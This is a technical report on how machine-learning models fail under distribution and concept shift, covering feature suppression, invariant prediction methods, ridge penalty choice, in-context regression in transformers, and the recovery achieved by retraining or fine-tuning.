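Suppressing a feature is a mistake if it has weakened but is still the best one available. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyzes this case for a yes/no output and two yes/no inputs. The stable input matches the output equally often in every population, while the reliability of the "shortcut" input varies. Li proves that logistic regression with a ridge penalty follows the shortcut alone once the shortcut is more reliable than the stable input in the training data.

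In Li's simulation, the stable input is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut is right 90% of the time in the source, so the model follows the shortcut. Suppressing the shortcut makes the model follow the stable input instead, which gives an error rate of 22.5%. That is worse than the 15% error rate from following the shortcut in a target where it is right 85% of the time, but better than the 65% error rate in a target where it is right only 35% of the time. Suppression therefore helps only when the shortcut's accuracy in the target is below 77.5%, however accurate it was in the source. The training data are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to predict whether suppression will help.

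### Suppressing a feature in a neural network

In a linear model, replacing an input with its mean is equivalent to setting its weight to zero and adjusting the intercept. In a neural network, the replacement itself can introduce an error. Suppose a network has learned 3x1 + x2², where x2 has mean 0 and variance 1. With x2 fixed at 0, the network outputs 3x1, but x2² contributes 1 on average, so every prediction is 1 below the expected output. Averaging the network's output over many values of x2 drawn from the data avoids this error. In the examples in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, predictors that fill in the mean are far from the true expected output.

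A feature may also be something the network computes from its inputs, such as the background of a photograph, which depends on thousands of pixels. The usual approach is then to remove the feature from a hidden layer, whose values form a vector h for each case. If the feature corresponds to a direction u of length 1 in that layer, subtracting (u · h)u from h removes it and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. Subtracting (u · (h − average h))u instead sets the feature to its mean. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe an ideal version that recovers the underlying features from the input and multiplies the unstable ones by zero. In a real network, one direction may capture only part of a feature, and the later layers can still use the rest.

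Shrinking the output weights is gentler. The prediction is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, so the one-half rule applies to those weights too if the values are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, as in the X1 and X2 example, the other output weights need refitting, which can restore the influence of a value that was only partly suppressed. Arjovsky and colleagues multiply X2 by a number c before a final least-squares fit. X2 has no effect when c is exactly zero, but when c is tiny and nonzero, the fitted weight on X2 grows to compensate and the prediction is the same as without the scaling.

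### Finding stable features from several source populations

Labelled data from several source populations, often called environments, can be used to find inputs whose relation to the output stays the same across all of them. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters and colleagues, 2015) proposed a method for this called invariant causal prediction. For every subset of the inputs, the method tests whether one regression fits all the environments, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors. It reports only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes. If the environments differ only in ways that do not act on the output directly, the set of direct causes passes the test, so every reported input is a direct cause, except with a small probability that the user sets.

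This rule's weakness is that it often returns no inputs. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the output is y = 2A + B plus noise, C is a noisy measurement of y that is more accurate in the second environment than in the first, and D is irrelevant. All eight subsets without C pass the test. The empty set is one of them because y has the same distribution in both environments. No input is in every passing subset, so the method returns none, and a user who relied on this result would have to predict a constant. If A and B also varied more in the second environment, only subsets containing both would pass, and the method would return A and B. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) notes that identifying the causes usually requires very many environments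 or special assumptions.

Gu and colleagues look for a stable set of inputs to which no other useful input can be added without making the coefficients vary. Here that gives A and B, which is the right answer. But C is informative in both environments, so leaving it out raises the mean squared error from 0.75 to 1 in one and from 0.5 to 1 in the other. Gu and colleagues make the same point with photographs of cows and camels. If 95% of cows stand on grass in one environment and 70% in another, a stability test discards the background, even though it would still help wherever more than half of the cows stand on grass.

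Searching through the subsets is also slow, since 20 inputs have more than a million of them. Gu and colleagues prove that even deciding whether two environments share any non-trivial stable set is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. As a compromise, they add a penalty to ordinary least squares. The penalty on each weight is larger the more the predictions would vary between environments if that feature were included. With no penalty, the result is the ordinary pooled fit. Under extra assumptions, a large enough penalty gives the stable set alone. Intermediate penalties shrink the weights on unstable features without removing them.

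Some evidence suggests that the basic idea works when interventions change the features. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) compared methods for predicting one gene from others after experimenters had intervened on some of the predictors. A constant predictor did comparatively well when the interventions were on genes that do not cause the target gene, while the inputs were still good predictors when the interventions were on its causes. The method that searched for a stable subset of the inputs gave reasonable results in both situations, and the others did well in only one.

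### Invariant risk minimization

For images or text there is no list of meaningful inputs to choose from. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore look for a representation, meaning a set of features computed from the input, on top of which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. Their practical version, IRMv1, trains a whole network on the sum over environments of

loss + λ × (slope of the loss when the output is multiplied by w, at w = 1)²

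Under squared loss, the slope in an environment is zero exactly when the best rescaling c there is 1. The penalty therefore raises the loss for predictors whose best rescaling differs between environments.

In the X1 and X2 example, with σ² = 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, the only linear predictors with no penalty are X1 itself and the constant 0. But the penalty can be weak. The least-squares predictor from the first environment relies mostly on X2, yet multiplying it by just 1.02 minimizes its loss in the second. Its total loss, including the penalty, is lower than that of X1 unless λ is above about 10.

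Each environment adds only one condition, so a few environments cannot rule out many unstable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues study a linear model of classification with unlimited data and prove that the ideal version of the method finds the right predictor if there are more environments than unstable features. With fewer environments, the method relies on unstable features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training loss than the right one. In the nonlinear case, they construct a predictor that is nearly optimal for the penalised objective and almost identical to the right one on the training environments. On target environments far enough from those, it behaves like a predictor from ordinary training, and its accuracy is close to zero if the unstable correlations reverse.

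*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical version, IRMv1, can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems and can perform worse than ordinary training. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) reports that IRMv1 still overfits to unstable features, and extends the penalty to artificial environments beyond the observed ones. *DivIL* (2025) addresses the opposite error, over-invariance, in which a strict penalty can also discard minor features that are stable and useful.

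### Do stable features help on real tables?

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks about health, employment, education, benefits and politics, each with separate source and target populations. For each task, they used published research to pick the inputs that clearly cause the output, and a wider group that arguably do. In all 16, models that used every input were more accurate on the target than models limited to the causes. Even adding inputs that the output causes, such as high blood pressure when predicting diabetes, improved accuracy on the target. Invariant risk minimization usually scored within the range of standard models trained on the causal inputs, and invariant causal prediction did not select better inputs than the researchers had. In simulations, models limited to causal inputs were more accurate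 on the target only when the shift was strong.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three of these tasks and found that many inputs labelled causal were among those whose relation to the output had changed most. In the income task, these included race and place of birth. Many of the other inputs had barely changed, so they should be kept under the one-half rule, whatever their causal role. The researchers also simulated the opposite case, in which the coefficients on all non-causal inputs change sign, and there the model limited to the causal input performed best. If the inputs are independent, dropping the non-causal ones in this case removes three quarters of the loss they cause.

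According to Reddy and colleagues, shifts in hidden variables can make even a true cause's relation to the output unstable. A non-causal input can then help by standing in for the hidden variable. *When Shifts Happen*, the conference slides by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues on that work, gives accuracies by group of inputs. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, reached 69.9% on the target with causal inputs, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all of them. An ordinary neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal inputs (73.8%) than with all of them (73.3%). In another comparison, an ordinary network fell from 83.7% on the source to 80.9% on the target. Invariant risk minimization fell slightly less, from 67.7% to 65.5%, but it was already 16 points behind on the source.

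## When does more source data make the frozen model worse?

More source data brings a model closer to f_S, which can increase its error on the target. Suppose the output no longer depends on the inputs in the target, so predicting zero is best. Ridge regression with no data sets every weight to zero, so its excess risk on the target is zero. With unlimited source data, its weights equal β_S, and its excess risk is all the variance that the inputs explained in the source. Nguyen and colleagues mention this extreme case and solve ridge regression exactly for any amount of source data and any strength of concept shift.

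### The penalty

Ridge regression picks the weights b that minimise

average of (y − b·x)² over the source sample + λ × (length of b)²

The trainer chooses the penalty λ. With λ = 0 the method is ordinary least squares, and a larger λ shrinks the weights further towards zero. The shrinkage is stronger in directions where the inputs vary less. If the sample's inputs have variance v along a direction that is uncorrelated with the others, the fitted coefficient is on average v/(v + λ) times the true one. With λ = 0.1, that is 91% of the true coefficient for a variance of 1 and 50% for a variance of 0.1.

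A penalty helps because small samples contain chance patterns, and smaller weights reproduce less of them. It also builds in an assumption, since ridge regression treats every coefficient as centred on zero before any data arrive (*LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, 2026).

Trainers usually choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out source cases. For P independent inputs with variance 1 and N source cases, the best value for the source approaches a simple formula when both numbers are large:

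λ = (P/N) / SNR

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance that the inputs explain in the source divided by the noise variance. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026) proves that the slope of the risk curve is a positive number times (signal × λ − noise × P/N), so the curve has its only minimum where that bracket is zero. With P = 100 weights, N = 200 cases and an SNR of 1, the best penalty is λ = 0.5, and it goes to zero as the data grow. If the trainer held the penalty at 0.25, even unlimited data would leave every weight a fifth too small, as in the ridge example earlier.

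### Bias and variance in the large limit

For a given set of source inputs, the average excess risk over the noise in the source outputs is the sum of two parts:

bias = (b̄ − β_T)ᵀ Σ (b̄ − β_T), where b̄ = Ψ(Ψ + λI)⁻¹ β_S

variance = (σ²/N) × trace of Σ Ψ (Ψ + λI)⁻²

Ψ is the covariance of the inputs in the source sample, and Σ is their population covariance, which is the same in source and target. I is the identity matrix, σ² is the noise variance in the source, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. As before, β_T appears only in the bias.

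Ψ differs from sample to sample, which makes both formulas awkward to use. Nguyen and colleagues therefore let N and P grow to infinity with their ratio γ = P/N fixed (the thermodynamic limit). The randomness then averages out, and the bias and variance converge to fixed values. The limiting bias has the same parts as the decomposition in the section on calculating the loss: a source bias, the shift term and a cross term. Only the shift and cross terms contain β_T.

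For independent inputs with variance 1 and the source-best penalty, the result becomes very short. The excess risk of any fitted weights b is

(length of b)² − 2 b·β_T + (length of β_T)²

Let m be the average of v/(v + λ) over all directions in the sample, which is the fraction of β_S that the fit has learned. The product b·β_T then averages m × β_S·β_T. The squared length of b has a part from the signal, proportional to v²/(v + λ)² in each direction, and a part from fitted noise, which at the source-best penalty is proportional to λv/(v + λ)². They add up to v/(v + λ), so the squared length averages m × (length of β_S)². Putting these together,

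excess risk = (length of β_S)² × [κ² + m(1 − 2κ cos θ)]

The fraction m depends only on γ and the SNR. It equals 1 − (√(a² + 4γλ) − a)/(2γ), where a = 1 − γ + λ, and rises from 0 with no data to 1 with unlimited data.

### The boundary at one half

With no data (m = 0), the excess risk is κ², in units of the squared length of β_S. With unlimited data (m = 1), it is 1 − 2κ cos θ + κ², which is the shift term. Since the formula is linear in m, more source data always lowers the excess risk if κ cos θ is above one half and always raises it if κ cos θ is below one half. As shown earlier, the fully trained model beats a constant predictor above this same threshold. With a single feature, the threshold reduces to the one-half rule.

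The table gives the excess risk for an SNR of 1.

| Source cases per weight | Fraction learned, m | No shift | κ = 1, cos θ = 0.8 | κ = 1, cos θ = 0.5 | κ = 0.3, cos θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

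The column with cos θ = 0.8 has the same κ and angle as the running example in which the weight on x2 changes sign. Its κ cos θ is 0.8, so more source data lowers the excess risk, though never below 40% of its starting value. In the last column, the target coefficients are 30% of the source coefficients, κ cos θ is 0.3, and the excess risk grows more than fivefold as the model learns the source. In the column between them, κ cos θ is exactly 0.5 and the amount of data makes no difference.

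Noise enters only through m, so it doesn't change the boundary, but it does change how quickly the risk moves from one endpoint to the other. If the SNR rises from 1 to 4 at one source case per weight, m rises from 0.38 to 0.61. The excess risk without a shift then falls from 0.62 to 0.39. In the last column, where the concept shift is strong, the cleaner source data raises the excess risk from 0.24 to 0.33, and more source data also raises it.

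Nguyen and colleagues call the boundary a phase transition. The lowest risk achievable with any amount of source data is κ² on the strong side and 1 − 2κ cos θ + κ² on the weak side. The two expressions are equal on the boundary, but their slopes differ there.

### Shrunken, rotated and dead coefficients

A shift can cross the boundary by, for example, shrinking every coefficient by the same factor κ. Then cos θ stays at 1 and the boundary is at κ = 1/2, where the risk is a quarter of the squared length of β_S. With unlimited data, the risk is (1 − κ)²‖β_S‖², so shrinking the coefficients to 80% gives a risk of only 0.04‖β_S‖².

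If the coefficient vector keeps its length but rotates by an angle θ, more data hurts once θ exceeds 60 degrees. With unlimited data the excess risk is 2(1 − cos θ), compared with 1 for a model trained on no data. The excess risk is 2 when the old and new coefficients are at right angles and 4 when they are opposite.

Some features may keep their coefficients while the coefficients of the others drop to zero. If the features that keep their coefficients hold a fraction q of the squared length of β_S, then κ and cos θ both equal √q, and κ cos θ equals q. The excess risk is q with no source data and 1 − q with unlimited source data, so more source data hurts when q is below 1/2. Sign changes reach the boundary at a smaller fraction of the squared length. If the coefficients holding a fraction f of it change sign, cos θ is 1 − 2f and the boundary is at f = 1/4. In the running example f is 1/10,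 which is below the boundary.

### Inputs with unequal variances

When all inputs have the same variance, the target risk either only falls or only rises as source data is added. Nguyen and colleagues found that the risk can change direction when half the inputs have ten times the variance of the other half. Each half carried half of the signal, the SNR was 1, and they tuned the penalty numerically for the source. If the shift affected the low-variance inputs strongly enough, the target risk fell and then rose with more source data. If it affected the high-variance inputs, the risk rose to a peak and then fell.

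More source data can make the frozen model worse because the model learns high-variance directions first. The penalty shrinks coefficients most in low-variance directions, and noise obscures them most there, so the model needs more data to learn them. In an idealised version, the model fully learns the high-variance half before it learns any of the low-variance half. In units of the variance explained in the source, each half adds κ²/2 to the excess risk before the model learns it and (1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²)/2 afterwards, where κ and θ are the values for that half. The table shows the result when one half of the coefficients drops to zero in the target.

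| What the model has learned | Low-variance coefficients drop to zero | High-variance coefficients drop to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High-variance half | 0 | 1 |
| Both halves | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first column, the model learns something from the early data that still holds, then something from the later data that is obsolete. In the second column, it learns the obsolete part first. The exact curves are smoother because the two stages overlap.

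Principal component regression drops the low-variance directions before fitting, so it would keep the model at the favourable middle row in the first column and at the worst row in the second. The curves also show why a short trial can mislead. If the target error rises when the source data is doubled, it may be approaching a peak, after which more data would lower it.

### Why this is not double descent

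Double descent is a better-known way for more data to hurt, and it can happen without any shift. Least squares without a penalty does badly when the number of cases is close to the number of weights, because the fit reproduces the noise almost exactly. With 100 weights, the average excess risk from noise is about 11 times the noise variance at 110 cases, equal to the noise variance at 200 cases, and a ninth of it at 1,000. This excess risk is also moderate with far fewer cases than weights, if the trainer uses the smallest weights that fit the data. As cases are added, the error therefore spikes near 100 cases and then falls.

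The spike comes from variance, and a well-chosen penalty removes it. Nguyen and colleagues used the source-best penalty partly because, without a shift, the risk then always falls with more data, so any rise in their curves comes from the concept shift. They also chose it because trainers can approximate it by cross-validation on source data. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) proves a partial converse, that for any fixed positive penalty and no shift, the risk rises with more data over some range at some noise levels. An analyst who sees a rising curve should therefore first check whether the penalty was kept constant as the sample grew.

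If a model has the wrong form, such as a linear model of a curved relation, its loss can also rise over some range as source data is added, even with a well-tuned penalty. Nguyen and colleagues rule this out by making both the source and target relations linear.

### Transformers that fit a regression in context

A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can perform regression on examples in its prompt without changing its weights, so the theory can be tested with those examples as the "source data". Nguyen and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer with an embedding size of 128 on 2²⁰ (about a million) regression tasks. In each task, the output was a different linear function of 32 independent inputs, plus some noise. The network saw a series of input–output pairs and then predicted the output for one more input.

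The test used 10,000 new tasks in which the examples followed β_S but the correct answer to the question followed β_T. The prompts contained up to 48 examples, or 1.5 per input dimension. Longer prompts reduced the error when the shift was weak and increased it when the shift was strong. The errors closely matched the curves for optimally tuned ridge regression. For target coefficients with κ² = 0.1, for example, the theory gives an excess risk of 0.10 with no examples, 0.28 with 16 and 0.46 with 48.

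The paper's text gives a noise variance of 0.5, which implies an SNR of about 64 with 32 standard normal coefficients, but the caption of its results plot gives an SNR of 128. The two would agree if 0.5 were the standard deviation. The discrepancy matters little here because both SNRs give the same rounded predictions for κ² = 0.1 and the boundary does not depend on noise.

The match is stronger evidence than a simulation of ridge regression would be, because nobody programmed the penalty into the network. But it covers only linear relations, in a network trained on them. In this setting, a long context hurts only because the question follows a different relation from the examples. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that when test tasks come from the same distribution as the pretraining tasks, longer contexts at test time can only reduce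 the error. A mismatch between training tasks and test tasks is a different kind of shift, for which *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) derives an error term that grows with the mismatch.

A second experiment used inputs with two variances, in the same 10-to-1 ratio as before, and an SNR of 1. Only the coefficients of the high-variance inputs shrank, to κ² values of 0.6 and 0.3, with an unshifted case for comparison. The risk curve of a transformer trained on equal-variance inputs had a marked peak, larger than the theory predicts for ordinary ridge regression. The risk curve of a transformer trained on inputs with the two variances followed the theoretical curve for a different penalty, which penalises each weight in proportion to the variance of its input. This is equivalent to rescaling all inputs to the same variance before fitting.

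Rescaling removes the peak because the model no longer learns one half first, so the effect of the shift is averaged over the two halves. For κ² = 0.3 in the high-variance half, the shrinkage factor is 0.55, so the combined κ cos θ is (1 + 0.55)/2, or about 0.77. This is a weak shift, so more examples help. How a transformer responds to a misleading context therefore depends partly on the inputs in its earlier training, even when the contexts are identical.

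### Image classifiers with shuffled components

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the effect extends to classification using MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST, which contains images of clothing. They trained logistic regression classifiers on 10,000 to 60,000 images for 2,000 passes through the data. They then split the test images into principal components, which are uncorrelated patterns ordered by how much they vary. They kept the high-variance components and shuffled the low-variance ones across images, so a test image of a 3 might receive the fine detail of a 7. Each shuffled component kept its distribution but lost its relation to the label.

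More training images raised test accuracy when most components were intact and lowered it when few were. The theory predicts this pattern for a shift in low-variance features, because the extra images mainly help the classifier learn components that are useless in the test.

The agreement is only qualitative, and the test is less clean than the regression experiments. Shuffling combines components from different images, which creates pictures unlike any in the source, so the test includes some covariate shift as well as concept shift. Nguyen and colleagues also do not describe tuning a penalty for these classifiers, so the argument that distinguishes their regression curves from double descent does not directly apply.

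*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) develops a theory of yes/no classifiers in the same kind of limit. The training labels follow one linear rule and the true labels follow another, and the trainer discards some examples before fitting. The paper calls the difference between the two rules "label shift", but in this report's terms it is concept shift.

### The best penalty for the target

The harm from extra data in these results depends on using the penalty that suits the source. Patil and colleagues instead study the penalty that gives the lowest risk on the target. They prove that with this penalty, this risk never rises as the number of cases per weight grows, however the inputs or coefficients change, if the noise levels and the source signal stay fixed.

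When the coefficients shrink to 30% of their source values, the penalty determines whether more source data helps or hurts. With the source-best penalty, the excess risk rises from 0.09 with no data to 0.24 at one case per weight and 0.49 with unlimited data. With the target-best penalty, it falls from 0.09 to 0.06 and then to 0. The target-best penalty is about 7.2 at one case per weight, compared with 1 for the source-best penalty. With unlimited data it is 2.33 instead of 0, which multiplies every weight by 1/(1 + 2.33) = 0.3, the same factor by which the coefficients shrank.

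For independent inputs with variance 1 and unlimited data, ridge regression always divides the source coefficients by 1 + λ. The penalty can therefore do no more than the rescaling discussed earlier, whose best factor is κ cos θ, and the best penalty is

λ = 1/(κ cos θ) − 1

If κ cos θ is zero or negative, no finite penalty is large enough, so the best predictor in the family is a constant and more source data makes no difference. If κ cos θ is above 1, the best penalty is negative, which makes the weights larger than those from an unpenalized fit to the source data.

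Patil and colleagues prove that, with limited data, the best penalty is negative if the source noise is negligible and the target coefficients are suitably aligned with the source ones. With fewer weights than cases and independent inputs of equal variance, κ cos θ above 1 is enough. By contrast, without a concept shift, the best penalty is never negative when there are more cases than weights. In their example, with two cases per weight and target coefficients twice as large as the source ones, the best penalty was positive for the source and negative for the target. The fit breaks down if the penalty falls below a limit close to minus the smallest variance along any direction in the sample.

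A negative λ can also help when weights outnumber cases. Even without a penalty, the smallest weights that fit the data leave out part of the signal, which acts as a built-in penalty. A negative λ can cancel some of it but adds variance. Treating the ridge penalty as a prior on the weights gives another way to enlarge them. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* notes that a penalty can pull towards any chosen set of weights, and that a positive one enlarges the weights if that set lies further from zero than the unpenalised fit.

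Patil and colleagues also tested the idea on MNIST, with a regression that predicted the value of the digit. As they removed digits from the test set, the best penalty fell from 1.03 for the full set to 0.48 without the 4s, 0 without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. It fell further when they also removed the 1s. In another run, they increased the training set from 25 to 200 images and retuned the penalty on the shifted test distribution each time, and the risk fell steadily for all five degrees of shift. These runs support the general point about penalties but provide little evidence about concept shift, because removing digits changes which images occur and leaves their correct labels the same.

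A penalty chosen on the source works much better when only the inputs change. Patil and colleagues show that if the true coefficients have no preferred direction, the best penalty on the source is also the best after any covariate shift, so ordinary cross-validation still works. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, reach the same conclusion for very wide networks with random hidden weights. For narrower networks, they found that tuning on the shifted inputs gave an error that never rose as the network grew, while tuning on the source left a double-descent peak.

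*Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (Timmermans and Alvarez, 2026) gives a way to calculate the source-best penalty from estimates of the coefficients and the noise, with less computation than the usual search. The calculation takes about as much computation as one extra fit when cases outnumber weights, and two when they do not. In simulations, it came close to the best possible penalty across many sample sizes and noise levels. But the method is designed for new cases from the source population, so after a strong concept shift the penalty it finds would be too small.

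Finding the target-best penalty requires some knowledge of κ cos θ, and therefore target labels or an assumption. Patil and colleagues treat it as known and leave the problem of estimating it aside. For someone without labels, the theory supports a larger penalty than cross-validation suggests if the coefficients have probably weakened, and gives no support for it if they have probably grown. (Choosing the source penalty so that later retraining works well is a separate problem with a different answer.)

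### What linear theory does not settle for deep networks

One part of the result holds for any model under squared loss. A frozen model whose predictions average zero on the target data has a lower loss than always predicting zero if and only if the slope from regressing target outputs on its predictions is above one half. For a perfectly trained linear model with equal-variance inputs, that slope is κ cos θ. For a deep network, an analyst can estimate the slope from a modest number of labelled target cases, without knowing what the network has learned.

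The effect of intermediate amounts of source data is less certain. Ridge regression starts from fixed inputs and learns high-variance directions first, whereas a deep network learns its own features, which change as the data grow. More source data could improve a hidden feature that the target also needs while making the output weights worse for the target. The linear formulas don't cover this case because their only features are the inputs.

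Adding a random hidden layer makes the model nonlinear, but the exact solutions still cover only linear relations. Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that when the number of inputs, the width of the layer and the sample size grow together, such a network can learn only linear functions of its inputs.

Nguyen and colleagues also note that the relation they study changes once and abruptly, while many real ones drift, and that they describe a failure without proposing a remedy. Their additional data come from the same source population. Developers who enlarge a training set often add new places, periods or kinds of text, which changes f_S and may move it towards f_T. They can check a particular network directly by training it on, say, a tenth, a third and all of the source data and scoring every version on the same labelled target cases. If the error rises with the amount of source data, the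 cause may still be double descent, a fixed penalty or a passing peak, so they would have to retune the regularisation at each size before attributing the rise to concept shift.

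## How much is recovered by retraining part of the model on new labels?

Labelled target cases can be used to retrain a model as well as to score it. Last-layer retraining, also called linear transfer, keeps the network's hidden layers fixed and refits only the output weights. Fine-tuning trains every weight on the target cases, starting from the source values. Negative transfer means that discarding the source model and training from scratch would have given a lower target risk.

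Tahir and colleagues derived the average risk of all three methods for linear networks under a pure concept shift. The inputs are independent and normal with variance 1, the source data are unlimited, and β_S and β_T both have length 1, so the size of the shift depends only on the angle θ between them.

### What the hidden layers keep

A linear network multiplies its inputs by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step between them. Its prediction is β·x, where β is the product of the matrices, so it can't represent any function that a single layer couldn't. The extra layers matter for transfer because they determine the intermediate values the network computes.

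With two layers, the prediction is xᵀW₁W₂, where W₁ has a column of input weights for each hidden unit and W₂ is a single column of output weights. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), the matrix W₁ᵀW₁ − W₂W₂ᵀ stays constant. If the weights start out tiny, this matrix is close to zero, so by the end of training W₁ᵀW₁ almost equals W₂W₂ᵀ. Since W₂ has only one column, the columns of W₁ must then nearly be multiples of one vector. Once the network has learned the source, W₁W₂ equals β_S, so that vector must point along β_S. In deeper networks, the same argument applies to each pair of adjacent layers in turn, starting at the output.

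Every hidden unit therefore ends up computing a multiple of the source prediction, β_S·x, which is 3x1 + x2 in the running example. The inputs (x1 = 1, x2 = 0) and (x1 = 0, x2 = 3) would then produce the same hidden layer values, although the target relation, 3x1 − x2, gives 3 for the first and −3 for the second.

Tiny starting weights put the network in the feature-learning regime, where training reshapes the hidden layers. With large starting weights, a network can instead fit the source in the lazy regime, where its hidden weights hardly change. Its hidden layers then discard less information, but they also contain nothing learned from the source, so Tahir and colleagues expect little gain over training from scratch.

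### The floor under last-layer retraining

Whatever output weights the trainer now chooses, the prediction is b × (β_S·x) for some number b. In this model, then, last-layer retraining is just the rescaling of the whole output discussed earlier. To find its risk, split the target coefficients into a part along β_S and a part at right angles to it:

β_T = cos θ × β_S + sin θ × ν, where ν has length 1

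A regression of the target outputs on β_S·x estimates b = cos θ. The part along ν is invisible to the hidden layers, so in this regression it acts as extra noise with variance sin²θ. With n target cases and a noise variance of σ², the average excess risk is

sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2)

More labels improve b, which shrinks only the second part. The first part, sin²θ, remains however much target data is used, because a better b cannot recover a direction that the hidden layers have lost.

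When cos θ = 0.8 and σ = 0.2, the frozen model has an excess risk of 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.40, and last-layer retraining cannot reduce it below 0.36. Retraining therefore recovers at most a tenth of the excess risk, and it needs 13 labelled cases to do better than the frozen model. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, so 13 cases are enough whether the model has 5 inputs or 500. Retraining recovers much more when the relation keeps its direction and changes only its strength or sign, because sin θ is then zero. A few dozen labels then remove nearly all of the excess risk.

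A ridge penalty on the output weights does not lower the floor. With plenty of target cases, the excess risk becomes 1 − cos²θ × (1 + 2λ)/(1 + λ)². For cos θ = 0.8, that is 0.36 without a penalty, 0.39 at λ = 0.25 and 0.52 at λ = 1. The refit has already found the right scale, so further shrinking only moves away from it. (With only a handful of target cases, a small penalty would still help slightly by steadying the estimate of b.)

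### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

Write t for the number of target cases per weight. If t is below 1, the target inputs do not reach every direction, and many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. A network trained from scratch with tiny starting weights finds the smallest such set, which leaves the coefficients at zero in all the directions that the data did not reach. Its average excess risk is

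(1 − t) + tσ²/(1 − t) when t is below 1

σ²/(t − 1) when t is above 1

The term 1 − t is the share of β_T in the unreached directions, and the rest is fitted noise.

Fine-tuning differs only in the unreached directions, where the coefficients keep their source values instead of staying at zero. The loss there is (1 − t) times the squared length of β_S − β_T, so the excess risk is

2(1 − cos θ)(1 − t) + tσ²/(1 − t) when t is below 1

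With more training cases than weights, only one set of coefficients minimises the training loss. Fine-tuning and training from scratch both reach it, so the fine-tuned network retains nothing from the source. The table gives the excess risks for cos θ = 0.8 and σ = 0.2 in a model with many weights.

| Target cases per weight | Frozen | Last layer retrained | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
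| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning beats last-layer retraining between about 0.11 and 0.89 cases per weight. With more cases, noise causes the double-descent spike in fine-tuning's error, which last-layer retraining avoids because it estimates only one number. With two cases per weight, the source model no longer helps, and training from scratch leaves an excess risk of 0.04, a ninth of that from last-layer retraining.

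These formulas assume that training continues until the loss stops falling. Practitioners often stop fine-tuning earlier, so a real fine-tuned model would still be partly shaped by its source weights, even with plenty of target data. It would also fit less of the noise when there is about one target case per weight.

### When transfer is negative

In directions that the target data do not reach, the fine-tuned network predicts the same as the frozen model, while a network trained from scratch predicts a constant. Fine-tuning is therefore better than training from scratch when cos θ is above one half and worse below it. The same threshold determines whether more source data helps. With cos θ = 0.3 and half as many target cases as weights, the excess risk is 0.74 for fine-tuning and 0.54 for training from scratch.

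Last-layer retraining is worse than training from scratch when the scratch model's loss falls below the floor. With more target cases than weights, this happens when t − 1 exceeds σ²/sin²θ, which in the worked case means above 1.11 cases per weight. With fewer cases than weights, it can happen only if cos θ is below 1 − σ. In the worked case cos θ equals 1 − σ, so the two methods tie at 0.8 cases per weight. If cos θ were 0.6 instead, last-layer retraining would be worse between 0.39 and 0.93 cases per weight and again above 1.06. Between those ranges it would be better only because noise makes the scratch model's loss spike.

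Without noise, training from scratch leaves 1 − t of the variance unexplained and last-layer retraining leaves 1 − cos²θ. Transfer is therefore negative when t exceeds cos²θ, the share of the target function that the hidden layers can still express. At cos θ = 0.8, a model trained from scratch does better than the retrained one once there are more than 64 target cases per 100 weights.

### Networks with ReLU units

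Real networks are not linear, so Tahir and colleagues ran a similar test with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output a weighted sum of the inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. A fixed "teacher" network with 100 such units and 100 inputs generated noise-free target outputs. The source outputs came from the same teacher with some of its units deleted at random. The researchers trained a network of 1,000 units on unlimited source data, then refitted its output weights on target cases.

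After source training, they measured how similarly the hidden layer represented each pair of inputs. The resulting grid of similarities was nearly indistinguishable from the source teacher's. So although the network had ten times as many units as the target teacher, it had kept only the features that the source task used, as the linear theory would suggest.

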